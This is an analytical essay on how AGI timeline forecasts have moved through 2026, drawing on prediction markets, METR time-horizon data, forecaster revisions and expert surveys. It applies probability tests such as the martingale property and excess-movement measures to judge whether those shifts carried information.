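Naam raises a serious objection to using time horizons this way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tasks a computer can grade are tidier than real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI succeeds on much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies. He adds that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. If he is right, time horizons overstate how quickly AI is becoming useful, though they can still show whether progress on a given kind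 of task has sped up.

Nor do longer software tasks bring either Metaculus question much closer to being settled.

### Why the dates came forward again in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought forward their forecasts for an "automated coder". They define this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

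Both had previously assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now chose 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo had also required an AI that could complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut the task length to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. On a plain exponential trend, this threefold cut brings his forecast forward by about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. Roughly a third of his revision may therefore have come from his impression of Opus 4.6.

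By August the project had a method that relied less on time horizons, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The method starts from how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers there were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

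The answer depends heavily on the first number:

| Speed-up in mid-2026 | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in a METR study | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff may overrate their employer's product.

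Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave him nearly the same date as a method based on revenue and the old one based on time horizons. The agreement is some support for the date, but he chose the inputs to all three methods, and the team concedes in the update that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Overall, the dates moved only slightly earlier. The team also announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this, so the assumption may account for part of any difference between them and the newer ones.

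The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on a capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic had not released the models responsible, so outsiders could not have seen their effect directly.

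Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. Lifland's median for an AI that can fully automate AI research moved from around 2030 to 2027. The project's forecasters now gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest single reason.

This evidence is awkward to rely on so heavily. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR warned that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but a company with staff that productive might be expected to progress at more than twice its old speed. Limited computing power or slow experiments could explain some of the difference, and exaggeration could explain the rest.

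In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought they came late. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months and that forecasters should not have needed METR to confirm it. He put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Metaculus's October medians predate the report.

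On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

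The estimate is low because Anthropic postponed only pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, and is continuing its research. Lifland expected a longer delay from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to develop more capable ones. By his estimate, if the company kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

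The figure of two or three days is the difference between two runs of one model, with and without the delay. An error in the predicted dates affects both runs and partly cancels out, so the figure can be more precise than the medians, which had just moved by years. It would be wrong if new pretrained models matter more to research than the simulation assumes.

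## Testing whether the movement carries information

A forecast can move because its makers learned something or because they changed their minds for no good reason. We can use probability theory to tell the two apart without knowing anything about AI, but the method works directly only on some kinds of countdown and needs a lot of data.

### The rule for a fixed-date probability

Take the chance that AGI arrives before 1 January 2030, and call a forecaster's present figure *p*. Over the next month the forecaster will see one of several possible pieces of news. Each piece *s* has a probability P(*s*), and after seeing it the forecaster will hold a new figure, P(AGI | *s*). The average of the possible new figures, weighted by how likely each one is, comes to:

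Σ P(*s*) × P(AGI | *s*) = Σ P(AGI and *s*) = P(AGI) = *p*

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one piece of news will turn up, so the sum includes every way AGI could arrive and counts none twice. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations. For a series of forecasts, it gives the martingale property, which means that a rational forecaster's next probability for a fixed event equals, on average, the present one. Someone who gives the event a 30% chance today but expects to give it 40% on average next month already has reason to give it 40%.

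The words "on average" matter because the direction of the next change is often easy to predict, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election should be 99% sure that their probability will rise when they read the result in the newspaper. But the likely rise is one point and the unlikely fall is 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

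Carlsmith also infers from the rule that nobody should see more than a one-in-*x* chance of their probability for something ever growing *x*-fold. For example, a forecaster at 10% who saw a 60% chance of reaching 20% would in effect be giving the event at least a 12% chance.

### Why a median date can keep moving

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, and the median date is ten years away. That yearly chance, the hazard rate, is then 6.7%, because a 93.3% chance of no AGI each year compounds to a 50% chance of none in ten years. If a year passes with no AGI and no other news, the hazard rate is unchanged. The median is still ten years away, so the median date has moved a year later.

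| Date, if AGI has not arrived | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | End of 2036 | 29.3% |
| End of 2027 | End of 2037 | 24.2% |
| End of 2028 | End of 2038 | 18.8% |
| End of 2029 | End of 2039 | 12.9% |
| End of 2030 | End of 2040 | 6.7% |
| End of 2031 | End of 2041 | 0% |

The right-hand column satisfies the martingale property even though it falls in every row. At the end of 2026, there is a 6.7% chance that AGI will arrive within a year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 93.3% chance that it won't, which would lower the probability to 24.2%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the starting figure of 29.3%.

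The median column has no such balance. It moves a year later whenever a year passes without AGI, and the forecaster knows this in advance. A forecaster can therefore be rational even if, as people complain, AGI is "always ten years away" in their forecasts.

An average date does follow the rule. In this example the average is 14.4 years away, and the 6.7% chance that AGI arrives about 14 years before then offsets the 93.3% chance that the average shifts one year later.

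A median that keeps getting earlier is harder to justify than one that keeps getting later, because the passing of time alone can only push a median later. Moving it earlier takes other news. A few such moves can still be likely in advance. For example, a forecaster who thinks that AI will either stall soon or reach AGI will bring the date forward each year it doesn't stall. But if the forecaster gives a stall a 20% chance each year, there is only a 33% chance of five years without one. A long run of earlier dates therefore means that either the news was surprising or the forecaster's original date was too late.

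### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test for excess movement from the martingale property. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a forecaster whose probability keeps changing should, on average, be getting closer to 0% or 100%.

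Take a price that goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30% and up to 50% again:

- Movement: 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12
- Fall in uncertainty: (0.3 × 0.7) − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.21 − 0.25 = −0.04
- Excess movement: 0.12 − (−0.04) = 0.16

After three large swings, the market's forecast is more uncertain than when it started. For a single step from *p* to *q*, the excess of movement over the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). Each rise from 30% to 50% contributes 0.08 to the excess, and the fall from 50% to 30% contributes nothing. The test therefore detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, but it can't detect a problem with any step that starts there.

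Over the life of a question, expected movement equals the initial uncertainty, because no uncertainty remains once the question resolves. A market that opens at 30% should produce 0.21 of movement on average, including the final jump to 0% or 100%.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In sports markets on Betfair, a large betting exchange, price movement roughly matched the fall in uncertainty once the economists filtered out the rapid price changes that trading itself causes.

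A single series can prove very little. A rational forecaster at 30% has at most a 60% chance of ever reaching 50%, then at most a five-in-seven chance of falling back to 30%, and then at most a 60% chance of reaching 50% again. The zigzag in the example could therefore happen to a rational forecaster up to 26% of the time. A longer zigzag is stronger evidence that a forecaster isn't rational. A comment under Carlsmith's essay uses the same reasoning to show that a rational forecaster has less than a 0.5% chance of making ten rises and falls between 20% and 30%.

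Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, which is equivalent to about 67 swings of 20 points. They think the true threshold is nearer 1.31, which is still about 33 such swings. However little a single series moves, it cannot prove that a forecaster reacts too little, because a rational forecast can approach its answer in tiny steps.

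Random pricing errors also look like excess movement. If each day's price is off by about two points in a random direction, the errors add about 0.29 a year to measured movement, more than a market opening at 50% should produce over its whole life. With monthly readings, they add only 0.01 a year. Skipping readings doesn't bias the test, so widely spaced ones are safer.

Applying the test to dates requires a limit on the possible dates, because Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of average dates could be rational if the possible dates are spread widely enough. The Big Clock has such a limit, because its last option is 2049. Its headline year was 2038 in March 2026, so its expected squared movement from then on could be at most (2049 − 2038) × (2038 − 2026), or 132. The rise to 2046 by May contributed 64, nearly half that maximum, in about two months. That could be rational if traders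 had learned a great deal that spring, but it looks more like noise.

### The test on real AGI forecasts

The test applies directly to Manifold's yearly markets because they have fixed dates. The blog post *Forecasting AGI* recorded their prices in February 2025, and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* lists those from early April. The Metaculus forecast is for a date, so it first has to be converted into a chance of general AI before a chosen day, here 1 July 2030. The median and quartiles give a rough figure if probability is spread evenly between them.

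| Forecast | Readings | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, AGI before 2028 | 47% (February 2025), 34% and 32% (April), 14% (November), 15% (May 2026) | 0.050 | 0.122 | −0.072 |
| Manifold, AGI before 2029 | 57% (February 2025), 52% and 56% (April), 29% (April 2026) | 0.077 | 0.039 | +0.038 |
| Metaculus, general AI before July 2030 | 50% (February 2025), 34% (October), 47% (October 2026) | 0.043 | 0.001 | +0.042 |

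The two Manifold markets are about almost the same event over almost the same months, but one moved too little and the other too much because they started at different prices. The first fell from 32% to 14%, which counts as removing uncertainty because the price moved further from 50%. The second crossed 50% as it fell from 56% to 29%, so traders were nearly as unsure as before.

AGI markets will also tend to show too little movement for as long as AGI doesn't arrive. In the constant-hazard example, the probability falls from 29.3% to zero over five years. Total movement is only 0.017, while uncertainty falls by 0.207, even though the forecaster made no mistakes. The two quantities are equal only on average over all possible futures, and the large jumps occur in the futures where AGI arrives. The shortfall in the first row is therefore not evidence that traders react too slowly, and excess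 movement before AGI has arrived is somewhat more suspicious than it looks.

The November 2025 rule change makes the Manifold rows even less useful for this test. The martingale property applies only to forecasts of a single fixed event, and the largest step in each row runs from before the change to after it.

The Metaculus row has no such break. The crowd's median went from mid-2030 to June 2033 and back to November 2030 in 20 months, and the crowd ended about as uncertain as it began. Another reading from early 2025 put the median at July 2032, and starting from that one would lower the excess to about 0.03. But the three rows together contain only 0.17 of movement, and Augenblick and Rabin advise against relying on their averaged test with less than 3. Testing whether forecasters overreact would require dozens of AI questions collected over several years.

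### Too slow, or surprised?

Since 2020, the Metaculus median dates have moved more than 20 years earlier for weakly general AI and about 40 years earlier for general AI. One explanation is that forecasters had the evidence early but updated on it too slowly, so an outsider could have predicted the revisions. The other is that something happened that few people had reason to expect.

Carlsmith uses his own record to argue that forecasts can move too slowly. He was estimating the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, but the reasoning also applies to timelines. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that someone would build sufficiently advanced systems by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems were built. Yet he expected to be much more worried than that if he actually faced machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion.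 He soon more than doubled his estimate.

He thinks people expect better AI in the abstract but don't believe it until they use it. The latest chatbots surprised him at a gut level, even though he had predicted that they would improve quickly. He suggests imagining the next model now. A forecaster who expects an impressive model next year, and knows that seeing it would move their date earlier, should make most of that change today.

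The timing supports this. By 2020 researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power. Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast to around 2030 by November 2020, well before the crowd's large revision.

But the evidence of 2020 looks clearer in hindsight than it was. One commenter on the essay recalls that people used the same trends to argue for *late* AGI. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace a single training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so they argued that progress had to slow soon. Forecasters could not yet know that the real doubling time was about six to ten months, or that models gained more from extra computing power than the published scaling laws implied.

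Another commenter argues that a run of revisions in one direction can also be rational when forecasters are learning about a trend that itself changes slowly. The pattern is obvious afterwards, once the trend is known, but the forecasters had to discover the trend as they went.

Carlsmith's one-in-*x* limit helps to judge how large the surprise was. If the 2020 crowd assumed a constant hazard rate, its median of 2050 for weakly general AI implied about a 16% chance before September 2027. By October 2026 the crowd gave that date 50%, roughly a threefold rise, which could happen to a rational forecaster up to one time in three. For general AI, the same calculation gives a rise from 14% to 50%, with a limit of 28%. A shift of decades in the median thus amounts to a fairly ordinary change in the probability for a fixed date. If the 2020 crowd had instead given September 2027 only 5%, the limit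 would drop to 10%, and the case that its earlier forecast was wrong would be stronger.

The pattern of forecast changes also fits surprise better than slow updating. Slow updating should produce many small steps in the same direction, but most of the shift came within one year, and the date for weakly general AI then moved later. A reader who decided in spring 2023 that the crowd was always too slow, and subtracted a few years from its date, would have done worse than one who left the date unchanged.

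Sarma and colleagues think the shift across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power strengthens the signal, because the methods are independent. The agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one website caused the shift. But all three could still have moved too late, because the people whose judgements went into them could share a blind spot.

Some psychological evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people in an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If forecasters follow this pattern, they underreacted to the scaling laws and are now overreacting to each month's product launch.

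The shifts in opinion during 2025 and 2026 fit the second half of this. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) recorded a video on why so many experts had moved their AGI dates later, but by the time he published it, their views were already shifting back. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Agents did improve over those months, but Wiblin went through the new evidence point by point and found it less decisive than it first appeared.

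### Betting on a countdown's next reading

Some markets settle on what a countdown will show, so nobody has to wait for AGI. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is a long list of yes-or-no options, which its creator, who posts as mr_mino, plans to settle around 1 January 2027. Two of them concern timelines:

- "Metaculus will predict AGI before 2030" pays out if the Metaculus estimate is earlier than 2030 at any point in 2026. On 24 December 2025 it was May 2033.
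- "My median ASI timelines will shorten" depends on the creator's own median date for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. On 27 December 2025 it was March 2033.

The options pay out like any other Manifold market, but within a year, so the cost of tying up money distorts their prices much less than it does in a market on AGI itself. The Metaculus option is also easy to settle, because someone can read a number off a web page without having to decide what counts as AGI.

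The crowd's median can fall before 2030 only if its probability of general AI by then reaches 50%. In October 2025 its quartiles implied about a third. A rational crowd at 33% has at most about a two-in-three chance (33/50) of ever reaching 50%, and a smaller chance of doing so within a single year. If traders had priced the pre-2030 option at 90%, they would have been claiming that the crowd's date was predictably too late. A reader who trusted them should then have moved the Metaculus date earlier at once.

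Traders do not seem to have been that confident. Neither timeline option was among the 20 highest-priced in February, April or June 2026, when the lowest prices on those lists were 72%, 67% and 74%. By late October the Metaculus median had reached November 2030, about three quarters of the way from May 2033 to the target. The median did move a long way, but nobody had shown that the move was predictable.

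The option on the creator's median has no such benchmark, because a median date needn't be a martingale. With no news the median should drift later, so Yes holders need news in their favour. The wording is also ambiguous. A median of September 2033 at the end of 2026 would be later than before but fewer years away, so both sides could claim to have won. The dates in the rules suggest that No would be the better answer.

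Bettors can also influence what they are betting on, since Metaculus gives the newest forecasts the most weight. If all 1,900 or so forecasts on the general AI question were still active in October 2026, about 13 new users who put all their probability before 2030 could have pulled the median below that year. They would have needed to hold it there only briefly, because the option pays out on a single reading. Metaculus would presumably remove 13 accounts that it recognised as one person, but it would be harder to object to 13 friends or a podcast's audience. The creator's median is even easier to influence, since one person holds it, judges the result and trades in the market. The pool for the whole list is only about 3,200 mana, so nobody has much reason to do this, but a real-money version would need better protection.

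Even when traders are honest and accurate, the price here forecasts opinion. A trader who correctly believes that AGI will arrive in 2028 loses the Metaculus bet if the crowd stays unconvinced through 2026, while one who thinks AGI is 50 years away can win by buying before a wave of excitement. Other options on the same list depend on what AI can do. In February, traders gave a 90% chance that METR's time horizon would exceed 20 hours during the year, and METR has since reported longer horizons, although on a new set of tasks. Questions like this are more useful to someone who wants to know about AI rather than about forecasters.

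### Signs of news and signs of noise

Readers who don't compute excess movement can make rougher checks, starting with whether a change lasts. In early April 2025, Manifold's price for AGI before 2030 rose from 61% to 65% in a day, and by 13 April it was back at 61%. One or two trades had caused the rise.

A quick reversal is good evidence that a price change was noise, but a lasting change is weaker evidence of news. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to have their price pushed up five points, pushed down five points or left alone, so the bets carried no information. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A smaller follow-up on markets with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

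One likely reason is that traders treat the price itself as evidence, so a meaningless bet can persuade them. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their five-point pushes worked because they were small enough to look plausible. Markets with more traders, more trading, or a matching market on another site were harder to push. Manifold's later yearly markets on AGI have few active traders, and other sites offer only questions about somewhat different events, so a stray bet could easily distort their prices for months.

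When forecasts move on several sites at once, the cause can't be a stray bet or a change in one site's rules. In 2025, the forecast dates moved later almost everywhere. Manifold's price for AGI before 2028 fell from 47% in February to 14% in November, and the Metaculus median for general AI moved later too. Traders also became less confident that OpenAI would soon announce AGI. In February, *Forecasting AGI* found prices of 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket for an announcement in 2025. Near the end of the year, The Information reported prices about half as high for an announcement in 2026.

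This kind of agreement shows that the changes had a common cause, but the cause could be a change of mood. The same people use several of these sites, read the same posts and can see the prices on each site. Opinion swung back quickly in 2026, which suggests that mood was at least part of the cause.

The most useful check is whether measured AI abilities changed in a way the forecaster did not expect. A good forecast can stay the same while abilities grow along a predictable trend, because it already includes that trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland had reason to revise their forecasts in April 2026 because the time horizons METR measures were growing faster than they had assumed.

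Probability theory limits how much an expected event can raise a forecast. If a forecaster gave an observation a probability of *r*, seeing it can multiply their probability of AGI by at most 1 ÷ *r*. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the next model will break a record, and it does. Their 30% chance of AGI by 2030 can then rise to 37.5% at most. If it rises to 50%, they either learned something else or didn't believe the 80%. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so that finding could support a very large revision.

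## Comparing the countdowns with expert surveys, forecaster panels and bond markets

The Metaculus crowd's median forecast for general AI is November 2030, while AI researchers' median is 2047. The researchers gave their forecasts three years before the crowd's latest one, and they answered a differently worded question about a harder event. Each of these differences can move a date, so not all of the 17-year gap is disagreement about AI.

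### The survey behind the 2047 date

The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023. It wrote to people who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). AI Impacts asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the "full automation of labour" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

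| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the next fourteen months. AI Impacts contacted authors from more conferences in 2023 than the two it had used in 2022, but authors from those two gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else, so the wider sample doesn't explain the drop. Oddly, the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks on the way to HLMI, such as folding laundry, came forward by only one year on average.

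With a response rate of 15%, the survey could be biased if enthusiasts were more likely to reply. AI Impacts paid people to take part and revealed little about the topic beforehand, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not dominate the survey, but most of the dates came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

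No newer figures from this series were available by early 2026. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, but AI Impacts had not posted any on its blog by January 2026. The 2047 estimate therefore predates OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### How the wording moves the date

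AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to name either years or probabilities. Those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Because the assignment was random, the wording itself must have caused the difference. The published 2047 is a blend of the two.

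The cause is unclear. Someone asked when HLMI will be 90% likely may start by assuming that it will arrive, while someone who sees "50 years" on the form may take it as a hint about the right timescale. Countdowns probably have the same problem. Manifold's yearly markets fix the year and let traders set the probability, whereas Metaculus users draw a probability curve over dates. The same people could therefore produce a later date on Manifold than on Metaculus without changing their beliefs.

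The gap between HLMI and FAOL is far larger, at 69 years, and harder to justify. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption" in both questions, so Sarma and colleagues are wrong to explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest two possibilities. The first is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The second is that before the FAOL question, respondents had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a late date for automating all jobs.

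Survey respondents also gave something like a progress percentage, estimating how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This is some reason to prefer the HLMI date of 2047 to the FAOL date of 2116, though Thompson's countdown shows that such projections can be very unreliable.

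### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. The panel's experts are AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting) and to members of the public. Panelists take the task fairly seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

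*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

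These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so they are not comparable with a Metaculus median, which counts "never" as a late date. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% (50 ÷ 80) in the experts' conditional forecast, which a straight line between 2050 and 2065 reaches in about 2057. The experts were also forecasting when the panelists would agree, and the panelists might take a year or two to recognise a system that qualifies.

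Between 2025 and 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters somewhat raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. Members rated this on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

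Even a forecast from spring 2026 can be out of date. When the survey's eighth wave opened, the longest software task that an AI completed 80% of the time took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### The argument over the panel's scenarios

In 2025 the panel considered three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant. The moderate one falls between them. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

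However, panelists had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will pick it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most panelists will pick "rapid".

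After a critic pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute changed its report to describe the figure as an expected share of panelists, according to an update on the forum's copy of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading the question.

The critic also complained that the survey had no option for someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario. A later post from the institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), describes that scenario as a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant. The original wording described a more capable AI, one that could occasionally find new solutions to difficult problems. A defender replied that panelists had put only 28% on "slow", so few of them could have wanted a slower option. The reply is reasonable but weak, because the 28% is a guess about other people's opinions. The scenario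 results are best left out of any comparison with a countdown.

### The same question put to different groups

In most comparisons between groups, both the respondents and the questions differ, so either could explain a gap in the forecasts. The table contains only cases where the wording and the date were the same.

| Question | Asked in | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2012–13 | Attendees of an AGI conference 2040; the most cited AI researchers 2050 |
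| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 2016 | Researchers with a first degree from Asia 30; from North America 74 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2017 | Non-experts 2039; AI experts 2061; robotics experts 2065 |
| Share of panelists who will call progress by 2030 "rapid" | 2025 | Experts 23%; public 26% |
| Median year for AGI, if the panel agrees on it before 2100 | Spring 2026 | Superforecasters 2047; experts 2050 |
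| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Spring 2026 | Superforecasters 2028; experts 2030; public 2037 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours; experts 3.4; public 3 |
| AI's importance by 2040, on the ten-level scale | Spring 2026 | Experts 8.06; superforecasters 7.89; public 7.25 |

The top row comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the 2016 row from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2017 row from Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The dates are not comparable between rows. In the 2012–13 and 2017 surveys, for instance, HLMI only had to carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

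People who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. Walsh noted that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from the AGI conference and only 29 were among the most cited researchers, so the survey leaned towards early dates. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found the same pattern in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a survey of attendees at three conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the other two.

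Knowing more about AI does not push forecasts in a consistent direction. In 2017 the non-experts expected HLMI more than 20 years before the experts did, but in 2026 the public expected slower progress on software tasks than the experts did. The largest gap in the table, 44 years, is between researchers in the same field who had studied on different continents. Those educated in Asia gave earlier dates, as they did again in 2022 and 2023, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

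Experts and superforecasters now make very similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that the two groups mostly agreed in late 2025, and that where they disagreed, the experts expected more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters were giving earlier dates than the experts.

Two other studies compare groups but are of little help with AGI dates. METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI speeding up AI research, but that is too few people to characterise either group. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but they focused on the American economy.

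Older figures still circulate without their dates. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's own conditions for general AI and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. The Metaculus crowd's own median was mid-2057 in the spring of that year, so the superforecasters look extremely cautious only beside the more recent median of November 2030. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had followed AI more closely, gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030 in a 2023 update. Grace and colleagues list the team's median as 2043.

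### How much of the 17 years is disagreement

Very little of the gap between 2030 and 2047 comes from the forecasts being made at different times. In spring 2023, half a year before AI Impacts ran its survey, the Metaculus median for general AI was October 2031. Using that date instead of the current one narrows the gap by about one year.

The form of the question matters much more. Metaculus users place probability on dates, which is closer to naming a year for a given probability than to naming a probability for a given year. Researchers asked to name a year gave 2040 rather than 2047, so the wording may account for about seven years of the difference.

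The remaining gap of about nine years, between 2031 and 2040, could come from the definition, the choice of people and any real disagreement about AI. HLMI is a harder target than Metaculus's general AI, because a machine that fails at a single task doesn't qualify. Nobody seems to have asked the same people about both definitions, so the effect in years is unknown. The choice of people could plausibly explain the whole gap. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and in 2012–13 people who had chosen to attend an AGI conference gave dates ten years earlier than the most cited researchers did.

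The 2026 panel suggests that forecasts depend more on who makes them than on how they define AGI. Its definition doesn't require robot hands, unlike Metaculus's, yet the experts' overall median works out at about 2057. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect fast progress, also leave out robots, and their April medians were around 2029 and 2033 even though they require a system as good as top human experts.

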